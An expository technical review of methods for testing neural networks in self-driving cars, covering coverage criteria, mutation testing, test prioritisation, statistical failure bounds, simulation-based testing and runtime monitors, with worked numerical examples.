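Neuron coverage treats a neuron as either activated or not. DeepGauge, a set of criteria that Lei Ma and others published in 2018, measures how strongly it is activated. Engineers record each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data and divide that range into sections. Suppose a neuron's range is 0 to 10, in five sections, and four test images give activations of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12. The first three fall into two of the five sections, so section coverage for this neuron is 40 per cent. The fourth is higher than any activation in training and counts towards a separate criterion, strong neuron activation coverage. Boundary coverage counts activations beyond either end of the range, and top-k coverage counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer.

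*Surprise adequacy* measures how far a test input's activations are from those of the training data. One version divides two distances:

surprise = (distance from the test input to the nearest training example of the predicted class) / (distance from that example to the nearest example of another class)

If the first distance is 3 and the second is 6, the surprise is 0.5. If the distances are 9 and 6, the surprise is 1.5, which means the input is further from its own class than the two classes are from each other. Another version estimates how unlikely the activations are, given how densely the training examples cluster around them. Neither version has a maximum value. To turn surprise into coverage, engineers choose a lower and an upper limit, divide the range between them into sections, and count the sections that contain at least one test input. The upper limit excludes irrelevant inputs,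 such as a picture of an apple in a test of a traffic-sign classifier.

*Feature-combination coverage* is based on features of the inputs rather than on neurons. If the inputs vary in eight dimensions with four values each, engineers can't test every combination, but they can test every pair of values from different dimensions, such as "night" with "pushing a bicycle". There are 28 pairs of dimensions with 16 combinations of values each, or 448 in total. One test covers 28 of these, so engineers need at least 16 tests, and in practice somewhat more. If nobody has labelled the features, an autoencoder can learn some from the images, although the learned features have no names. The share of filled cells in a DeepHyperion map is a criterion of the same kind.

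### When more tests give less coverage

In 2023, Yuan and others proposed Neural Coverage, a criterion that measures how widely activations spread. It does not divide activations into sections, because any division is arbitrary. For a single neuron, the measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For a layer, it also includes how pairs of neurons vary together. The results for all layers are then added up.

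Kim and colleagues give a simple example in which adding tests lowers a score based on variance. Two tests produce activations of +10 and −10 in one neuron. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. Two more tests produce +5 and −5, and the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5. The score falls even if the two new tests are interesting borderline cases.

Yuan and the other developers had noticed this problem and proposed to update the score only when a test raises it. The result then depends on the order:

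| Order of the tests | After the first pair | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| ±10, then ±5 | 100 | 100 (the second pair is ignored) |
| ±5, then ±10 | 25 | 62.5 |

Kim and colleagues tested how much the order of the images matters by running the same test set through six image classifiers in 20 random orders. For the three classifiers trained on small photographs, the lowest score was between 0.84 and 4.22 per cent below the highest. For the three trained on ImageNet, it was between 7.46 and 10.42 per cent below. An engineer could get a repeatable score by fixing the order, but that order would be as arbitrary as the sections that Neural Coverage was meant to avoid. The last layer also contributed more than 89 per cent of the total, although the score is meant to describe the whole network.

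Neural Coverage has no maximum either. Its developers advise engineers to make the score as high as they can, which doesn't help them decide when to stop testing. Kim and Yoo, two of the critics, had introduced a competing measure, surprise adequacy, in 2019, but their arithmetic is easy to check. They also accept that Neural Coverage can still help a fuzzer choose which inputs to keep.

### Whether coverage tracks faults

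Early evaluations of coverage criteria did not separate the effect of adversarial images from the effect of a larger test set. Researchers added adversarial images to a test set, saw coverage rise, and concluded that higher coverage meant more effective tests. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, found that 5,000 ordinary photographs covered 58.5 per cent of one network's activation sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.8 per cent, while adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5 per cent.

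Their main study kept the size of the test sets fixed. They used nine pairs of network and dataset, including classifiers, two steering networks and a speech recogniser. For each pair and each kind of adversarial attack, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions, and calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. This correlation is 1 if sets with higher coverage always have a higher share, and 0 if the two are unrelated. They repeated this with sets of ordinary inputs only, correlating coverage with the share that the network got wrong. They count a correlation of 0.4 or more as at least moderate.

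| Criterion | Mixed sets: cases with at least moderate correlation | Ordinary inputs only: highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0 of 29 | 0.18 |
| Top-k neurons | 2 of 29 | 0.03 |
| Activation sections | 1 of 29 | 0.20 |
| Beyond the training range | 3 of 29 | 0.14 |
| Above the training range | 5 of 29 | 0.16 |
| Surprise (likelihood) | 13 of 29 | 0.12 |
| Surprise (distance) | 5 of 25 | 0.15 |

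The right-hand column matters more for a pedestrian detector, because it will mostly process ordinary scenes. Chen and colleagues say the values are low because errors are rare, so random test sets for an accurate network all have nearly the same error rate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two ImageNet classifiers got about a third of their test images wrong, and the highest correlation for either was 0.19.

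Surprise did better on the mixed sets, but its results depend heavily on the upper limit. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, one correlation fell from 0.71 to −0.86, presumably because many adversarial inputs no longer counted. They found no guidance on how to set this limit for a new network.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 networks, retrained each separately on three kinds of adversarial images, and measured coverage for all 100 with the original test images. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) with an estimate of how much an image must change before the network's answer changes. This result compares networks, so it doesn't show which of two test sets would find more faults in the same network. They also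 found, more usefully for a tester, no positive correlation between how much new tests raised coverage and how much retraining on those tests improved robustness.

Engineers can still use a coverage criterion to guide a fuzzer. Vekariya and colleagues found that fuzzed tests covered similar amounts of behaviour whichever criterion guided the search, so the one that needs the least computation seems good enough. But reaching 90 per cent neuron coverage is not evidence that the tests would have found the faults.

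### Measuring variety in the images

Measures based on what the images contain have done better. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, passed each test image through a separate, ready-made network and used its activations as a list of features. With one row of features per image in a table V, they calculated the *geometric diversity* of a test set:

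G = det(V Vᵀ)

For two images, this determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram formed by their feature lists. Images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) give an area of 1 and a diversity of 1. If the second image is more like the first, with features (0.8, 0.6), the area is 0.6 and the diversity is 0.36. Two identical images have a diversity of 0.

In experiments with four datasets and five networks, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that test sets with higher geometric diversity revealed more faults, while the coverage criteria did not correlate with faults. They grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault, so 50 failures with the same cause would count once. This is a sensible way to count, but it may favour geometric diversity, because that measure and the grouping both depend on image features.

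Zhang, Wang and colleagues later checked whether such groups correspond to separate faults (*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, 2026). They retrained networks on 85 per cent of one group. Average accuracy rose by 67 to 87 percentage points on the remaining 15 per cent and by 16 to 32 points on other groups. They conclude that each group is a distinct fault. The gains on other groups suggest some overlap, so the number of groups is better read as an estimate of the number of faults.

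Geometric diversity is useful for choosing between two test sets of the same size, but engineers can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Adding an image similar to one already in the set can lower it, and adding a duplicate reduces it to zero, which is why Aghababaeyan and colleagues remove duplicates first. It also works only while there are fewer images than features.

Feature-combination coverage does have the three properties. According to Kim and colleagues, one criterion of this kind, published by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa in 2023, correlates strongly with fault detection. This makes feature-combination coverage the most promising stopping rule of the group, though a single result is weak evidence. It also covers only the features on the list.

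### Planting faults to test the tests

In *mutation testing*, engineers put small faults into a program on purpose and run their tests on each faulty version, or *mutant*. If a mutant fails a test that the original passes, the tests have detected it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect. A low score means that the tests would probably miss real faults of the same kinds.

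For a neural network, the planted faults imitate mistakes that developers make in training, such as mislabelling some of the data or choosing a bad setting. Each mutant is a new network trained with such a fault. Training usually starts from random weights, so even two networks trained in the same way give slightly different answers. Engineers therefore need to train the original and the mutant several times each, and count the mutant as detected only if the difference in accuracy is too large to be chance.

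The surviving mutants can be more useful than the mutation score. Suppose engineers remove all night scenes from a pedestrian detector's training data and retrain it. If the mutant does as well as the original on the test set, the test set probably has too few pedestrians at night.

Kim and colleagues used this method to check an assumption behind Neural Coverage. Its developers had altered test images slightly, without changing the network's answers, and assumed that the altered images made a weaker test set than the originals. Of 101 mutants of a photograph classifier, the original images detected 44 and the altered ones 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it casts doubt on the assumption that they are worse. Each set missed more than half of the mutants, though some of those may behave just like the original network, in which case no test could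 detect them.

The main drawback of mutation testing is the amount of training it requires, since 101 mutants trained five times each would mean 505 training runs. It also covers only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant.

### Choosing which images to label first

A test car records far more images than people can label, so engineers need to choose. Many methods pick the images on which the network is least certain. DeepGini, which dates from 2020, gives each image a score of

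1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²),

where p₁ to pₘ are the probabilities that the network gives to the m classes. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a score of about 0.19, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.62, so people would label the second image first.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, compared 13 ways to order images, including one of their own. Their method keeps 30 versions of the network from different stages of training and favours images on which the versions disagree. The comparison uses a score that is 1 if every error comes before every correct answer. For one classifier of small photographs, the results were:

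| Order | All images | First 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.528 | 0.063 |
| Surprise (likelihood) | 0.787 | 0.502 |
| DeepGini | 0.942 | 0.541 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 0.952 | 0.563 |

Across ten image classifiers, the new method beat DeepGini by at most 0.033 on the full ranking and once did slightly worse. It gained more on text, in one case scoring 0.844 to DeepGini's 0.725. For images, DeepGini seems the better place to start because it needs only the network's outputs, while the new method needs 30 versions of the network from training, which a supplier is unlikely to hand over.

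All methods that rely on uncertainty can miss errors that a network makes with high confidence, as Liu and colleagues also point out. If a detector classifies a person in dark clothes as background with high confidence, that image goes to the bottom of the list and nobody labels it. Some of the labelling budget should therefore go to images chosen at random.

The best method also depends on what the labels are for. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 methods on handwritten digits, road images for steering, film reviews and Android apps, using 50 to 200 labels. In many of their experiments, half of the test inputs came from a shifted distribution, with shifts that included corrupted and adversarial inputs, a change of dataset, apps from later years, and a different mix of classes. They found that the methods' performance did not clearly change from one kind of shift to another. This is mildly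 reassuring, because engineers rarely know in advance which shift they will face.

Methods that choose varied inputs estimated a network's accuracy better than methods designed for that purpose. Methods designed to choose retraining data also did worse than others at that task, and the ranking for retraining changed considerably with the budget. Among the methods best at finding faults, those with better results took more computing time.

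Selecting test images that are likely to reveal errors makes the measured failure rate much higher than the true one. Suppose a network gets 100 of 10,000 images wrong, which is 1 per cent. If testers label only the 200 images the network is least certain about, and it got 80 of those wrong, the failure rate among the labelled images is 40 per cent.

### How many failure-free tests are enough

To estimate how often a component will fail, engineers need a random sample of the situations it meets in operation. Suppose it fails in a share p of them. If the tests are independent, the probability that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can look for the failure rate at which a clean result would be a 5 per cent fluke:

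(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If 30,000 independent tests pass without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the rate were higher, they would have seen at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, so they would need about 47,000 tests to support the same claim.

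Conventional critical software has failure rates below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Confirming such a rate by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years with one vehicle. This kind of testing can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 hours, and perhaps one in a million hours for a large fleet, but not 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A camera that takes 10 frames a second records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but these are not 30,000 independent tests, because misses tend to occur in runs of successive frames. If an average encounter with a pedestrian lasts 30 frames, those frames contain only 1,000 encounters. Counting each encounter as one test gives a bound of 0.3 per cent, which is 30 times weaker than the 0.01 per cent from counting each frame.

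### Why the sample has to match operation

The rule also fails if the tests come from a different mix of conditions. Suppose 98 per cent of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in clear weather and 2 per cent in fog. The detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog. Its failure rate in operation is

0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002,

or about 2 in 10,000. If engineers test it on 30,000 encounters in clear weather only, all of them will pass about three times out of four. The engineers would then claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 when the real one is twice as high. With just 300 tests in fog, they would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

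Inputs that a tool generates to cause failures can't be used to estimate how often the network will fail in use. If a fuzzer makes 30,000 images and the network gets 3,000 wrong, the 10 per cent measures how well the fuzzer finds failures, and a better fuzzer would produce a higher figure for the same network. A run with no failures doesn't support an estimate either, because the fuzzer may have tried only kinds of blur that the network handles well, and not the low sun and wet roads that drivers meet.

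Engineers can still test rare conditions more often than they occur, provided they know how common each condition is and choose tests at random within it. Suppose 30,000 tests in clear weather and 3,000 in fog all pass. The bounds are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and weighting them by how often each condition occurs gives

0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00012.

Both bounds have to hold for this total to hold, so the confidence in it is only about 90 per cent. A purely random sample of 33,000 encounters would have given a slightly lower overall bound, but only about 660 of them would have been in fog, so the bound for fog would have been nearly 1 in 200.

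A bound applies only to the network that engineers tested. If that network misses a pedestrian after 29,000 encounters without a miss and they retrain it on that case, its weights change and the earlier passes no longer count. They have to start the test again, ideally with encounters that neither the original nor the retrained network has been tuned on.

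## Testing the network inside a simulated system

Engineers let a network drive a simulated car to find out how the network's errors affect the car's behavior. They can't predict how often the car will hit pedestrians just from how often its detector misses them, even if they have a reliable estimate of the miss rate. A car can usually avoid a pedestrian whom its network misses for a single frame, and it can leave its lane even when every steering error is small. Letting the network drive the simulated car is a *closed-loop* test, because each output changes the images the network receives next. In an *open-loop* test, the network processes recorded images, which its outputs can't change.

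### How small errors add up

If a steering network's errors leave a car pointing 1° away from the direction of its lane, then at 30 km/h the car drifts sideways by about 15 centimetres a second and is about 1.5 metres off course after ten seconds. If the errors alternate between 1° left and 1° right, they roughly cancel out and the car stays in its lane. The average size of the error is 1° in both cases, so an open-loop test that reports only this average can't distinguish the two cases.

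The drift also changes the images. A network trained on recordings of careful drivers has rarely processed a view from the edge of the lane, so its errors may grow as the car moves away from the centre. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop tests can't measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover.

### How often the two kinds of test disagree

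In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) measured the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop tests. They ran three publicly available steering networks through 90 scenarios in the driving simulator PreScan. A network passed the open-loop test if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

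| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Passed open-loop only | Passed closed-loop only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

The two tests disagreed in 45.5 per cent of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3 per cent for Chauffeur and 60 per cent for Komanda. 150 of the 194 open-loop passes became failures once the network was driving. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° for every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

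These networks failed 224 of 270 closed-loop runs, perhaps partly because they were trained on real video but tested in a simulator. Open-loop and closed-loop tests might disagree much less often for a network that seldom leaves its lane. Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as road shape or weather, in which an open-loop test would be enough. None of their rules predicted agreement with more than 71 per cent accuracy.

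Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, replicated an earlier version of this study and disputed its main conclusion. They objected that averaging over a whole scenario can hide a burst of large errors just before the car leaves the road, and that the "right" steering angles came from an autopilot that followed a different path from the network's. They therefore used only the three seconds before each failure and took the right angle for each image from the most similar image in the training data.

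Stocco and colleagues trained Autumn and Chauffeur from scratch and tested them in simulation and on a small radio-controlled car. Each network had 18 scenarios in which corrupted images made the car leave the track and 18 in which it drove normally. The open-loop and closed-loop tests gave the same result in 94 and 100 per cent of the simulated scenarios, and in 83 and 86 per cent of the physical ones. When they averaged over whole simulated scenarios instead, the open-loop test missed 11 of 18 failures for Autumn and 9 of 18 for Chauffeur.

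But engineers can identify the last three seconds before a failure only after the car has failed. The replication is good evidence that large steering errors come before most failures, which helps with diagnosis, but much weaker evidence that open-loop tests can predict failures, especially since all the failures came from corrupted images and all the successes from clean ones. Engineers could still report the error over the worst three seconds of each recording alongside the average error.

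### Running the network in a simulator

Engineers first describe the scenario in a form that a computer can vary. Scenic, a language from the University of California, Berkeley, lets them give ranges instead of fixed values. In simplified form, a scenario with a crossing pedestrian might be:

```
ego = new Car with behavior DriveWithNetwork()
spot = new OrientedPoint ahead of ego by Range(20, 40)
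new Pedestrian right of spot by 3,
    with behavior CrossRoad(Range(0.8, 2.0))
```

"Ego" is the car under test. The engineers program the two behaviours separately. For each run, Scenic picks a distance between 20 and 40 metres and a walking speed between 0.8 and 2 metres per second.

They also need a simulator. *Towards a Review on Simulated ADAS AD Testing* (2023) counted 181 in the literature and named CARLA, AirSim and SUMO as the most popular. SUMO simulates traffic flow, so it can't supply camera images by itself. CARLA can, and it runs a test as a loop, which Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) describe in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*:

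1. The simulator sets up the road, weather, vehicles and pedestrians.
2. It produces the sensor data for the current moment, such as a camera image.
3. The driving system, including the real network, processes the data and outputs steering, throttle and braking.
4. The simulator moves everything forward by one small time step and returns to step 2.
5. When the car reaches its destination or time runs out, a program checks the run for violations.

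Engineers can calculate the requirement margin from the simulator's record of positions, as they did with an error model in place of the network.

### Searching for a failure

With the real network in the loop, a search can also vary what the camera records, such as the height of the sun or the brightness of the pedestrian's clothes. An *evolutionary algorithm* is a common way to search. Suppose the margin is the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, minus one metre. With invented numbers, the first four runs might give:

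| Run | Walking speed | Height of the sun | Clothing brightness (0 to 1) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 m/s | 50° | 0.2 | 2.1 m |
| B | 1.0 m/s | 8° | 0.7 | 1.6 m |
| C | 0.9 m/s | 60° | 0.8 | 6.5 m |
| D | 1.2 m/s | 40° | 0.9 | 5.8 m |

The algorithm discards C and D, which have the largest margins. It then combines A and B, for example by taking the walking speed and dark clothing from A and the low sun from B. It also changes one value slightly at random, such as the walking speed from 1.8 to 1.7 m/s. If the new run has a negative margin, such as −0.4 metres, the search has found a violation. Otherwise the algorithm adds the new run to the others and repeats the process. A real search starts with more runs and usually continues after the first failure.

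Simulation time limits the search. At five minutes a run, 200 runs take about 17 hours on one machine. Haq and colleagues used scenarios that took up to 20 to 30 minutes each, and at 30 minutes the same search would take 100 hours.

A more elaborate search does not always find more failures than random testing. An earlier study had reported that reinforcement learning combined with a search for several kinds of violation did find more. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* and found that the method did no better than random tests, although a redesigned version did. Engineers should therefore compare their search with random testing, using the same number of runs for each, to check that the search finds more failures.

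### Reducing many failures to a few causes

A search tends to find the same failure many times with slightly different values. Engineers can use *delta debugging* to find which parts of a failing scenario matter, by removing some parts and running it again. If the car still hits the pedestrian without the fog and the parked van, neither was necessary for the failure. After enough removals, many failures are left with the same few conditions, such as dark clothing and a low sun, and engineers can group them.

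This becomes unreliable when results vary between runs, a problem that *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses. Suppose the scenario without the van still fails half the time. A single run has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes, the engineers will wrongly conclude that the van was necessary. If they run it five times, the chance that all five pass is about 3 per cent.

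Engineers also need to know which part of the car's software caused the crash. They can repeat the failing run but give the braking software the pedestrian's true position instead of the network's output. If the car now stops in time, the network's errors contributed to the crash. If it still crashes, a more accurate network would not have been enough to prevent it.

### When repeated runs give different verdicts

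Software testers call a test *flaky* if it can pass or fail without any change to the test or the software. Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 scenarios ten times each in the simulator CARLA. In 40 of them (31.3 per cent), the number of violations differed between runs. In one scenario, the car met another at a junction and sometimes passed safely, sometimes got stuck and sometimes crashed. Results did not vary between runs in any of 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, though these scenarios involved a different driving network and no pedestrians.

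The 31.3 per cent figure probably overstates how often the verdict changes, because a run with one collision and a run with two count as different even though the car fails both. In the most variable scenario, the car drove through a barrier in every run, but CARLA reported between zero and five collisions. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect a fault in the collision sensor of the old CARLA version they used. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1 to 5 per cent of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure.

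Some of the variation may come from parallel tasks that finish in a different order from run to run. Rounding can also make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c). A tiny difference in a car's position can grow until it changes who reaches a junction first.

Repeating each test helps, but finding rare failures takes many repeats. If a scenario fails in 10 per cent of runs, ten runs will all pass about 35 per cent of the time, and engineers need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios, ten times each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes a run. A search also tends to select runs with unusually low margins, some of which are low by chance, so the runs it selects are worth repeating before engineers rely on them.

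The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests. This makes sense if the simulator is at fault, as with the barrier, but it's risky in a case like the junction, where slight differences in position decided whether the car crashed. Positions vary on real roads too, so engineers should keep such a scenario and record the share of runs that fail.

### Whether simulated failures happen on a real car

A network can fail in simulation because the graphics are unlike its training images, or pass because the simulator leaves out glare and worn lane markings. Haq and colleagues tested steering networks on pairs of simulated and real image sequences that required similar steering. For the networks Autumn and Komanda, the average error on the simulated sequence was within 2.5° of the average error on the real one in 96 to 97 per cent of pairs. This was true of only 66 per cent of pairs for Chauffeur, which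 did worse on the simulated images.

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared virtual and physical testing of a small self-driving car. Stocco and colleagues give its result as 60 per cent transferability between the two. That is low for a slow car on a short track with a purpose-built virtual copy, and it may not hold for a full-sized car in traffic.

One remedy is to run the same tests in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) explains that a result should be more reliable if the simulators agree on it. But two simulators may both lack realistic glare, and a failure that appears in only one may still be real.

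Other attempts try to make the images more realistic. Stocco and colleagues used a generator to translate real images into the simulator's style, producing pairs that showed the same scene. Networks trained on real images didn't always behave similarly on both versions, even though the images looked similar. The average steering errors on the two versions were within 2.5° of each other in 90 per cent of sequences for Chauffeur but only 39 per cent for Autumn.

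*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2025) adds image generators to a physics-based simulator to create conditions the simulator doesn't offer. The simulator still calculates how the car moves, so the generator has to keep the road in the same place. If the generator shifts a bend by half a metre, the network may steer correctly for the image and still leave the simulated lane.

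A *learned world model* is a network that replaces the physics as well, generating the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's actions. It can learn the look of real streets from video, but it doesn't automatically provide the true position of every pedestrian. Engineers may then need another network to detect whether the car hit someone. Ordinary driving data also contains few crashes, so a model trained on it is likely to generate its least reliable images in the situations that matter most for safety.

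Engineers can also include real hardware in the simulation. *A Multi Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* compared several such arrangements and found that mixed reality, which combines real and virtual elements, made perception more realistic without compromising safety or control. With any of these methods, engineers should repeat a random sample of simulated runs on a test track. The sample should include passes as well as failures, because repeating only the failures can't reveal failures that the simulator missed.

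### Networks that turn images directly into driving actions

An *end-to-end* driving network takes camera images and outputs steering and braking commands, or a path for the car to follow. If it has no separate list of detected objects, engineers can't check whether it detected a pedestrian, measure how often it misses one, or replace its perception with the objects' true positions to find the cause of a crash. Some end-to-end networks also output detected objects, but a correct box around a pedestrian doesn't prove that the pedestrian affected the planned path.

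The requirements therefore must describe the car's behaviour. To test whether the network responds to a pedestrian, engineers can run the same scenario with and without one. If the car brakes at the same point both times, it is probably reacting to something else. This comparison needs a repeatable simulator or many runs, since runs of the same scenario may turn out differently.

Open-loop tests of these networks usually measure the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such measures often penalise valid alternatives. For example, if a car can safely pass an obstacle on either side, a network gets a bad score for choosing a different side from the driver. A bad network can also score well. According to Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*,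 earlier researchers matched the best open-loop results on a popular dataset with a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration.

Wang and colleagues collected published results for end-to-end networks. Among seven networks, distance from the human path had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score (−0.36). A newer open-loop score, which checks the planned path for progress, collisions and leaving the road, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score among eight networks. *DriveE2E* (2025) found that even distance measures can be informative when the scenarios are difficult and varied, though open-loop and closed-loop tests still did not always rank networks consistently.

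Eight networks is a small sample, and the new score was inaccurate for some of them. SafeDrive had the best open-loop results for avoiding collisions but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because slow driving is reported separately under the scoring rules they used for this comparison, and two networks that made less progress than SafeDrive in the open-loop test scored higher in closed-loop driving.

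A closed-loop driving score doesn't measure safety. Under one version of the scoring rules, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.5, and each penalty for slow driving multiplies it by 0.7. A car with two slow-driving penalties has its score multiplied by 0.49, so it scores slightly lower than an otherwise identical car that hits a pedestrian. Engineers who use such a benchmark to judge safety should count collisions separately.

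## Detecting anomalous behaviour in operation

Engineers cannot find every failure through testing, and some will appear only on the road. They therefore add a *runtime monitor*, a separate check that runs alongside the trained component and raises an alarm when the car should not rely on its output. Mohseni and colleagues explain that monitors for ordinary software use fixed rules to detect hardware errors and software crashes. A neural network can miss a pedestrian without any software crash, so its monitor has to look for signs that an output is wrong without knowing the correct one.

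A monitor can check whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the activations have left the ranges or patterns seen in training, and whether the output has low confidence or conflicts with physics or another sensor. It can also check whether the car is still inside its operational design domain. The National Academies committee suggests using satellite positioning to check the location and computer vision to check for light, fog and rain.

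### Comparing images with the training data

SelfOracle is an input monitor that Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built around an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training on normal driving, an autoencoder tends to rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor works as follows:

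1. Engineers train the autoencoder on images from normal driving.
2. For each image, they calculate the *reconstruction error*, the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
3. They fit a curve to these errors (a gamma distribution, which suits positive numbers with a long tail) and choose a threshold that only a small share of normal images should exceed, such as 5 per cent.
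4. In operation, a program averages the errors of the last few frames and raises an alarm if the average is above the threshold.

Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and the autoencoder rebuilds them as 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The mean squared error is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.0075. An image in heavy rain might have an error of 0.05. If the system raises an alarm when the average error over three frames exceeds 0.03, one rainy frame between two normal ones does not trigger it, since the average is about 0.022, but three rainy frames in a row do, since the average is then 0.05.

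Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle with three steering networks on three simulated tracks. Each network drove each track under eight conditions, one normal and seven with darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination of these, for a total of 72 simulations. An alarm counted as a success only if it came at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. They compared SelfOracle with DeepRoad, an earlier method that measures how far an image is from a sample of the training images.

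| | SelfOracle, 5% threshold | SelfOracle, 1% threshold | DeepRoad, 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 77% | 56% | 33% |
| False alarms, changed conditions | 11.9% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| False alarms, normal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Alarms that were real, changed conditions | 28% | 32% | 12% |

SelfOracle clearly did better than DeepRoad, although Stocco and Calzana had to write their own version of DeepRoad because its code was not available. But more than two thirds of SelfOracle's alarms in changed conditions were false. The paper's introduction reports the 77 per cent alongside a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in normal conditions, but the detailed results give 4.6 per cent at that threshold.

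The early warnings are also partly due to the design of the experiment. Stocco and Calzana acknowledge that rain, snow and fog built up gradually, so the images became unusual well before the car failed. A sudden hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, would not produce unusual images in advance.

Another weakness is that SelfOracle doesn't analyse the driving network itself. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) points out that the monitor and the network share only their training data. If the network has a weakness that the autoencoder lacks, the monitor can't detect it.

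### Checking the ranges of activations

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) proposed a monitor that checks the network's internal activations. Engineers run the training images through the network and, for those it classifies correctly, record the activations in one or more layers near the output. For each class, the smallest and largest activations of every neuron in those layers define a *box*. When the network later predicts a class, the monitor accepts the prediction only if every activation in those layers lies inside that class's box.

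In Henzinger and colleagues' small example, the layer has two neurons and the training data gives these boxes:

| Predicted class | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| B | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |

Suppose the network answers "A" for three new images. The first image produces activations of 0.02 and 0.35, which lie inside the box for A, so the monitor accepts the answer. The second produces 0.40 and 0.48, which would be normal for B but not for A, so the monitor rejects it. The monitor also rejects the third, with 0.02 and 0.395, because neuron 2's activation is slightly too high. If engineers widen each range by 10 per cent, neuron 2's range becomes 0.264 to 0.396 and the monitor accepts the third image. Wider boxes cause fewer false alarms but let more unfamiliar inputs through.

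Boxes around the activations seen in training, like the boxes in Conspec proofs, include combinations of activations that never occur together in the training data. Henzinger and colleagues therefore group similar activations and give each group its own smaller box.

To test the monitor, they trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and used the rest as unfamiliar inputs. The datasets were handwritten digits, clothing, small colour photographs and German traffic signs. Checking an image took less than a millisecond. With five known and five unknown digits, widening the boxes by 9 per cent removed all false alarms. They found that figure using the same test images, so engineers would need to confirm such a setting on new ones. The traffic signs needed wider boxes because each class had too few training images to establish the normal ranges.

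Other monitors record patterns instead of ranges. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a version that records only whether each neuron is above or below a threshold. Checking these patterns can require a lot of computing resources. When Henzinger and colleagues tried such a monitor on a layer of 84 neurons, it ran out of memory.

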